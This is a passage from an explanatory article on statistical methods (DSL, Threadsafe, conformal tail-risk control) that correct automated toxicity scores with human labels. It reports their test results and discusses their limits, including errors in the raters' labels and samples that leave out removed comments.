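*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the guarantee requires the scorer to be independent of the labels used to correct it. If researchers choose a threshold or prompt to fit those labels, as Howard and colleagues did with their threshold, the scorer's errors look smaller on that sample than they are elsewhere. Researchers who want to tune a scorer need a separate set of labelled texts.

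### Correcting a regression

Most studies of online discourse want to explain toxicity, for example by a comment's place in a thread or its author's politics. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed design-based supervised learning (DSL) for such regressions. A model first predicts each text's human label from the scorer's output and other information. Each text then gets a corrected label:

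corrected label = prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of selection

The second part applies only to texts that people have labelled. Suppose a researcher randomly selects 100 of 10,000 comments for labelling, so that each has a 1% chance of selection. If the model predicts 0.3 for a comment that people would call toxic, its corrected label is 0.3 when it isn't selected and 0.3 + 0.7/0.01 = 70.3 when it is. A label of 70.3 looks absurd, but the average over many possible samples is exactly right:

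0.99 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 70.3 = 1

Because the correction is right on average for every comment, it also removes errors that are more common in one part of a conversation than in another. The researcher can use the corrected labels in an ordinary regression. DSL divides the texts into groups and predicts each group's labels with a model trained on the other groups, which keeps the predictions independent of the labels that correct them.

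Egami and colleagues tested DSL on 500 texts with toxicity labels. The language model Flan-UL2 scored 56.6% of them correctly, and its estimate of the share of toxic texts was off by 34.8 percentage points. With 100 human labels, DSL reduced the bias to 0.0 points, and its 95% intervals contained the true share in 94.8% of simulations.

This is due almost entirely to the human labels. The same 100 labels without a scorer also gave an unbiased estimate, with a typical error of 5.0 points compared with 4.9 for DSL. The scorer helped more in a test on misinformation, where it was right 77.6% of the time and using it reduced the typical error from 5.0 to 4.3 points.

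### Choosing which comments people label

A random sample can be wasteful when a few comments largely determine the result. Comments at the average reply depth provide almost no information about whether toxicity rises with depth, and a label that everyone can predict adds little. Yue and Vance therefore designed Threadsafe, a procedure that directs human raters to the comments whose labels would be most informative.

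The researcher first runs the scorer and some cheap classifiers on every comment, then has people label a small pilot sample. A statistical model learns to predict the human labels from the scores and each comment's place in its conversation. In four further rounds, Threadsafe selects comments for labelling and updates the model. Apart from a small share of purely random picks, a comment's chance of selection is proportional to:

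weight in the trend × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the model's estimate of the probability that people would call the comment toxic. If two comments have the same weight, one with *p* at 50% is about 3.6 times as likely to be selected as one with *p* at 2%. For a trend with reply depth, a comment's weight grows with its distance from the average depth. As in DSL, dividing each correction by the comment's chance of selection keeps the estimate unbiased, even if the scorer is very inaccurate.

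Yue and Vance tested Threadsafe with simulated audits. They took collections in which people had already labelled every comment, hid the labels and revealed only those each method selected. The table shows how often 95% intervals contained the right answer with 250 labels, for trends and for related measures of the scorer's false alarms.

| Method | Average | Worst combination of scorer, collection and measure |
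|---|---|---|
| Threadsafe | 94.9% | 92% |
| DSL | 93.1% | 79% |
| *PPI++* | 89.1% | 55% |

The other two methods did worst on trends with thread length, which depend heavily on comments in short threads, and a random sample of 250 contains few of those. With 1,000 to 8,000 labels, Threadsafe's intervals for trends were typically three-quarters as wide as DSL's, and DSL would need about 1.8 times as many labels to match them. Coverage also stayed close to 95% with scorers built to mislead the procedure, including one that gave the opposite of the human label in deep replies.

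On the news comments, the typical margin for the depth trend was 1.34 points per level with 250 labels, 0.54 with 1,000 and 0.16 with 8,000. A thousand labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false rise, which differed from the human trend by 1.05 points. Even 8,000 labels were too few to establish whether toxicity fell with depth, because the human trend of −0.12 was smaller in size than the 0.16 margin.

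These tests favour Threadsafe in one respect, because Yue and Vance chose its settings on the same collections, though with different combinations of scorer and collection. Some questions need many more labels. Measuring how far a scorer misjudged the link between toxic comments and toxic replies took 8,000 to 16,000 labels on news comments, and in six of 14 cases even 16,000 were too few. Sending raters to likely toxic comments also exposes them to more abuse.

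The width of the intervals also depends on how many raters label each comment. Intervals based on one randomly chosen rater were 1.53 times as wide as those based on the full set of raters, and intervals based on the majority vote of three were 1.16 times as wide. With a fixed budget, it may still be better to have one person label each of three comments than three people label one, because tripling the number of comments should reduce the 1.53 to about 0.88. But the result would then describe the average share of raters who object, not the majority's verdict.

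### Limiting the most toxic replies

A chatbot's developer may care less about average toxicity than about its worst replies. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses human ratings to set a toxicity-score cutoff that limits how toxic those replies can be.

The developer has the chatbot write several replies to each prompt in a sample, and people rate every reply. For each possible cutoff, the developer keeps only the replies with toxicity scores below it and records the worst remaining human rating for each prompt. The average of these ratings over, say, the worst tenth of prompts measures the risk at that cutoff. The developer adds a margin for sampling error to each risk. The chosen cutoff is the highest one where the total stays within a set limit, both there and at every lower cutoff.

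In use, the chatbot writes replies until one scores below the cutoff, or declines to answer. With a large enough sample of human labels, the risk as people judge it will stay within the limit about 95% of the time, however poorly the scorer matches human ratings. A poor scorer makes the procedure inefficient, because it requires a strict cutoff that also rejects many harmless replies.

Chen and colleagues tested this on replies by Meta's LLaMA 2, using Detoxify's scores in place of human ratings. The scorers were versions of Detoxify that the researchers had retrained on biased data. The method kept the risk within the limit, and it had to generate fewer replies as the correlation between the two sets of scores rose from 0.57 to 0.78. The experiment shows that the mathematics works, but not how much human rating a real chatbot would need. The researchers set the cutoff using 6,000 prompts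 with up to 32 replies each, which would be a great deal of work for people to rate. The guarantee also covers only prompts like those in the sample, so it could fail if users found a new way to provoke the chatbot.

### Errors that human labels bring with them

All of these methods treat the raters' labels as correct. Suppose that 6% of a forum's comments are toxic to its members, but the hired raters recognise only two thirds of these and label no other comments toxic. More labels will bring the estimate closer to 4%. The confidence interval will eventually exclude 6%, and nothing in the calculation will show the mistake. The only remedy is to recruit raters whose judgement the study is meant to measure.

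A poor definition of toxicity causes a similar error. If the rating form counts any rude remark as toxic, the corrected estimate will include rude jokes that drive nobody away from the discussion. Egami and colleagues warn that accurate labels may not be feasible for some concepts.

The sample also has to come from the collection that the conclusion is about. Wu and Resnick's data left out Reddit comments that moderators had removed, so their results describe only the toxicity that remained after moderation. Weighting can't make up for comments that had no chance of being selected. To measure how toxic Reddit's users are, a researcher would have to obtain the removed comments and have people label some of those too.
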